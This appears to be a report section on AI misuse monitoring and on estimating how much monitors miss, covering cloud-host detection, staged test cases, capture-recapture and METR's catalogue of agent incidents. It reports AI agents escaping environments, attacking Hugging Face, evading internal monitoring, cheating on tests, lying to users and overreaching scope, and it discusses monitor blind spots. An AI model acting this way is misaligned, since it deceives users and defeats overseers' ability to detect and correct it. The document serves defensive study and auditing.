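Bollinger and colleagues say that the most capable agents have to contact one of a few cloud companies for each step of their reasoning. If they are right, those companies could see signs of nearly all use of the most advanced AI, including use that its developers don't monitor.

The argument holds as long as leading models need a data centre and their developers keep the parameters private. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish agents that run entirely in a company's cloud, those built into other software, those that run partly on local machines and those that run only locally. They find that outsiders see less as use moves from the cloud to local machines, and warn that the opportunity for detection may be closing.

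Much harmful work also doesn't need a leading model. A fraudster can write fake dating profiles with a small one, and as small models improve, they will be good enough for more kinds of misuse. Suppose a dangerous ability appears first in a model that only a data centre can run, and 18 months later in one that fits on a private computer. Monitoring at the hosts then gives defenders 18 months to repair software, train the police or develop a vaccine. This delay is valuable, but monitoring can't control the ability permanently.

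Outside monitoring can also miss misuse or failure when a developer runs models internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running in OpenAI's own research environment, so an outsider watching traffic to AI companies would probably have seen little of the exchange between the agents and their model. A host could have supplied only records of heavy computing, which is normal for OpenAI.

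How much privacy users lose depends on what the hosts inspect. Records of who rented which machines reveal relatively little about the people who talk to a model, but hosts can seldom identify misuse from them. Reading the content would catch more, but where a provider already screens a conversation, a host that also reads it would catch only what the provider missed and would double the number of companies that can leak it. Content inspection would add most on rented machines that run open-weight models, where there may be no other monitor. However, the customers who rent these machines include hospitals and law firms that chose them to keep their data confidential. A government that could compel a few hosts to hand over content would also gain access to an enormous number of private conversations.

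A reasonable compromise is for hosts to verify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keep basic usage records, and examine content only when a target or another outsider gives them a specific reason. A fraudster who rents one chip would still go unnoticed until somebody complained. Hosts might catch that fraudster sooner if they routinely read everything, but this would also give both honest customers and criminals a reason to move to machines that no host can see.

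## Measuring how much the monitoring misses

Some harmful use also goes undetected on services that a provider does monitor, and the provider can't tell how much from the number of cases it catches. Suppose a provider bans 600 offenders in one quarter and 900 in the next. The table shows three changes that could each explain the increase.

| | Users | Offenders | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
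| First quarter | 10 million | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| A larger share of users misuse the service | 10 million | 1,500 | 60% | 900 | 600 |
| The service grows | 15 million | 1,500 | 60% | 900 | 600 |
| Detection improves | 10 million | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

The provider knows how many users it has, so it can check for growth. But it can't tell from the offenders it catches whether misuse has become more common or detection has improved. The number of missed offenders rises by half in the first case and falls by three-quarters in the second.

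Public incident counts are even harder to interpret. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, says its counts depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplies the largest share of its records, companies that disclose more are more visible, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. A malware campaign gets one record, however many victims it had. The paper therefore rules out using its counts to estimate how common failures are, how risky a vendor is or how well safeguards work. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, but warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

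To estimate what it missed, a provider needs evidence from beyond its own alerts. Four methods can supply some.

### Sampling unflagged conversations

The most direct method is to read conversations that the monitor did not flag. In the earlier screening example, the monitor misses about 14 harmful conversations a day out of 10 million. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations a day would find one of these about every ten weeks, on average.

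Finding nothing in one day's sample would also prove little. By the rule of three, 10,000 checks that find nothing are consistent with up to 3,000 missed conversations a day. Since the automated checks catch about 86 a day, that result would be consistent with a recall of either 86% or 3%.

Reviewers can find far more missed conversations by sampling those that came close to an alert. Stage one flagged nine or ten of the 14 missed conversations, but stage two wrongly cleared them. The table is based on the assumption that four of the other five scored just below stage one's threshold.

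| Where reviewers look | Conversations | Missed harmful ones | Expected finds in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unflagged traffic | about 10 million | about 14 | 0.014 |
| Flagged by stage one, cleared by stage two | about 99,000 | 9 or 10 | about 1 |
| Just below stage one's threshold | 100,000 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | about 9.8 million | 1 | 0.001 |

If reviewers read about a tenth of the conversations that stage two cleared, each missed case they find represents about ten. A single find in one day is compatible with anything from almost no missed cases to about 55 that day. Ten finds in ten days would narrow the range to between 5 and 18 missed cases a day.

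If each investigator checks 20 cases a day, checking 10,000 a day would take 500 people, so a model more capable than those in the screen would have to read the cases first. Any harm this model overlooks makes the estimate of how much the monitoring misses too low.

The main weakness of sampling near the threshold is that it finds mistakes the detector almost avoided. The detector may give a very low score to a kind of misuse its designers never considered, and random checks are too few to find it. Anthropic can look for such gaps with Clio, which groups conversations by subject. But its published Clio results exclude business customers, so they can't show what its classifiers miss in that traffic.

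### Inserting authorised test cases

A provider can also test its monitoring with cases for which it already knows the right answer. With written permission from management, a small team inserts staged cases into live traffic. The team records whether the system flags each case, whether an investigator opens the alert, what the investigator decides and how long each step takes. Investigators should not know which cases are tests, but someone outside the review team must, so that nobody reports a staged threat to the police.

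Five staged cases a day would add little to a queue of 1,085 alerts and would total 300 in 60 days. If 240 of the 300 cases led to the right response, the estimated recall would be 80%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points.

The team needs to follow each test case through filtering and human review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how companies check the agents their own staff use, with AI monitors that read records of the agents' actions afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI test these monitors with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 attacks, the filters discard 30 of those, and reviewers escalate 45 of the remaining 60, then the monitor has a recall of 90% but the whole process has a recall of 45%.

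OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Detectors usually score well on known test cases, because engineers adjust them until they catch those cases. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that looks for plausible but wrong output from an AI agent. Its first layer, which uses fixed rules, caught all six known cases but none of the four that the researchers had held back. With so few cases, the layer's true recall on new ones could still be as high as 53%. Even so, anyone who saw only the first result would trust the rules far too much.

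Old test cases are still useful for checking that a detector works at all. The researchers switched off the detector that each known case depended on, and all six cases then went unnoticed, which confirmed that those detectors had been catching them. They had good reason to check, because they had once discovered that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty strings for months, and so checking nothing.

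Staged cases can also be easier to detect than real ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector for unapproved AI agents on company computers. All but one of its synthetic agents displayed both of their telltale signals constantly, so a single scan would always find them, but real agents display their signals intermittently. If a real agent displayed both signals 10% of the time, one scan at a random moment would have a 10% chance of detecting it, and 20 such scans would have an 88% chance. The paper recommends running the detector silently on a pilot group for a few weeks, after informing and consulting staff, and reporting only totals.

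Replaying a past incident also tests a system on a familiar case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the recorded Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system.

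A live case in September is better evidence. When a model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI supplied these figures itself, and one quick detection does not show how many cases the system misses.

A provider can make its tests harder by asking an outside team to write new test cases and hiding them from the engineers who build the detectors. Once an engineer has used a case to improve a detector, the provider should stop counting that case towards recall.

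### Comparing two lists

If two observers search independently for the same kind of incident, the overlap between their lists indicates how many incidents both missed. Suppose one list contains 120 incidents, the other contains 80, and 24 are on both. The second observer found 24 of the first observer's 120 incidents, or 20%. If the second observer also found 20% of all incidents, the total is five times 80, or 400:

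estimated total = incidents on list one × incidents on list two ÷ incidents on both lists

The two lists together contain 176 different incidents, so both observers missed an estimated 224. Only 24 incidents appear on both lists, so the true total could be anywhere from about 280 to 500 when allowing for chance alone.

Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) applies it to disease surveillance, where researchers have used it to estimate how many cancers a registry missed and how many people in Portugal had tuberculosis. It also works for factory inspections. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), it requires the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found, which are 96, 56 and 24 in the example.

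The estimate is too low if the same thing brings an incident to both observers' attention. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and newspapers cover 200 of them. Both observers rely on newspapers, and one notices 60% of the covered incidents while the other notices 40%. Their lists again contain 120 and 80 incidents, but now 48 are on both, and the formula gives a total of 200. That is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, and it leaves out the other 800.

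This is a serious problem for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, since both depend heavily on the news. Comparing them would mainly estimate how many AI incidents the news covers. Even that estimate could be too low if both overlook the same countries' press. An editor of the AI Incident Database (2026) ran concentrated searches of news sources in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed.

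Other errors can make the estimate too high. If one list specialises in forged videos and the other in coding agents, they will share few incidents even when each covers its own subject well. Analysts may also fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event. If they missed 6 of the 24 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 400 to 533.

Matching incidents across the two public databases would be difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also listed 5,312 hazards. The two define incidents slightly differently, and the OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so later articles about one incident can become separate entries.

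A provider would do better to compare lists that come from different kinds of evidence, such as its own confirmed fraud cases and those that banks report. These lists are still not fully independent, since a bank's report may prompt the provider to investigate. A third list lets analysts test whether two of the lists overlap more than independent lists would. One of the cancer studies used three sources.

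### Searching old logs after a disclosure

When an outsider discloses a new kind of incident, a provider can search its old records for similar cases and see how many it caught at the time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face attack found three incidents that the company's monitoring had initially missed.

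With more cases, the provider could estimate recall. Suppose it caught 12 cases at the time and a later search finds 36 more. The original monitoring's recall was at most 25% (12 of 48), because the later search will also have missed some cases.

AI models do much of this searching, and the records can mislead them. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

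A provider can measure this weakness by planting staged cases in a copy of its records. If the search finds 30 of 40 planted cases, its recall is about 75%, so the 36 real cases it found are probably about three-quarters of a true total of about 48. The estimate of the original recall then falls from 25% to 20%. This correction works only if the planted cases are as hard to find as the real ones.

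The method can't find anything the provider has already deleted, and it covers only behaviour that somebody disclosed. A provider that searched for attacks on outside companies would learn nothing about how often its models had, for example, falsified test results.

### METR's collection of agent incidents

The June 2026 version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests of models that companies had shared with it, picking the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. An AI agent found another 24 by searching public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

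METR rates each incident on two scales. "Overreach" measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by escaping a test environment or using resources it was not meant to have. "Deception" measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task, while in the highest it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier.

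Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied."

This is good evidence that ordinary monitoring is worth having, because agents that fooled their users still left traces in the logs. It does not show that existing monitors would catch every such case, since METR judged that the evidence was available but did not report running a monitor on all 44 incidents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The British government test also showed that monitoring is not always in place.

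The collection is much weaker evidence about incidents that nobody documented. An agent that erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in it, so the absence of such cases partly reflects how METR found its examples. Even if the 44 incidents were a random sample, by the rule of three, agents could still have defeated the monitoring in up to about one incident in 15. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. The June version also predates the Hugging Face attack, in which, according to Charnock and colleagues, agents evaded internal monitoring.

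The sources also rule out comparisons between companies. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have disclosed more detail. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which explains that participating companies could withdraw without public notice and redact information about themselves.

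METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If companies also published the number of agent runs, outsiders could calculate how many incidents companies detect per run, but not how many they miss.

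### What an auditor should request

Companies and outside evaluators published a few of the necessary figures in 2026, mostly about agents inside AI companies. METR and Redwood estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system covered about 75% to 94% of the traffic from its internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the monitors caught 80% of the harmful activity in that traffic, they would catch 60% to 75% of all harmful activity by those agents.

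The estimate covers the system up to and including 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system. OpenAI says it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

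OpenAI has also published how long detection took in the replayed attack and the September case, and Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. GovAI concludes that outsiders still can't assess how well either company's offline monitoring works overall. No laboratory appears to have published an estimate of recall for customer traffic across the whole process, from the first automated check to the final response.

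GovAI recommends that companies report the share of activity they monitor, the share of realistic synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work continuously inside AI companies and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

An auditor should ask for separate recall figures for each level of severity. If a provider catches 950 of 1,000 staged spam cases but only 10 of 20 staged requests for help with a weapon, its overall recall is 94%, even though it misses half of the most dangerous cases. The auditor should also request the raw counts behind every percentage and choose the samples without the provider's help. The most useful figures are these:

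| Figure | What to request |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of activity that monitors actually examined, for each product, for zero-retention customers and for internal training and tests |
| Recall by severity | The number of new staged cases at each level and how many led to the right response, plus an estimate of missed cases from unflagged traffic |
| Delay at each stage | The typical and longest times from the start of harm to an alert, from the alert to human review, from review to action, and from discovery to warning any victim |
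| Backlog | The number of alerts received, opened and closed unread each week, and the age of the oldest open alert |
| Wrongful actions | The share of refusals, bans and police referrals that an independent reviewer finds mistaken in a random sample, and the number reversed on appeal |
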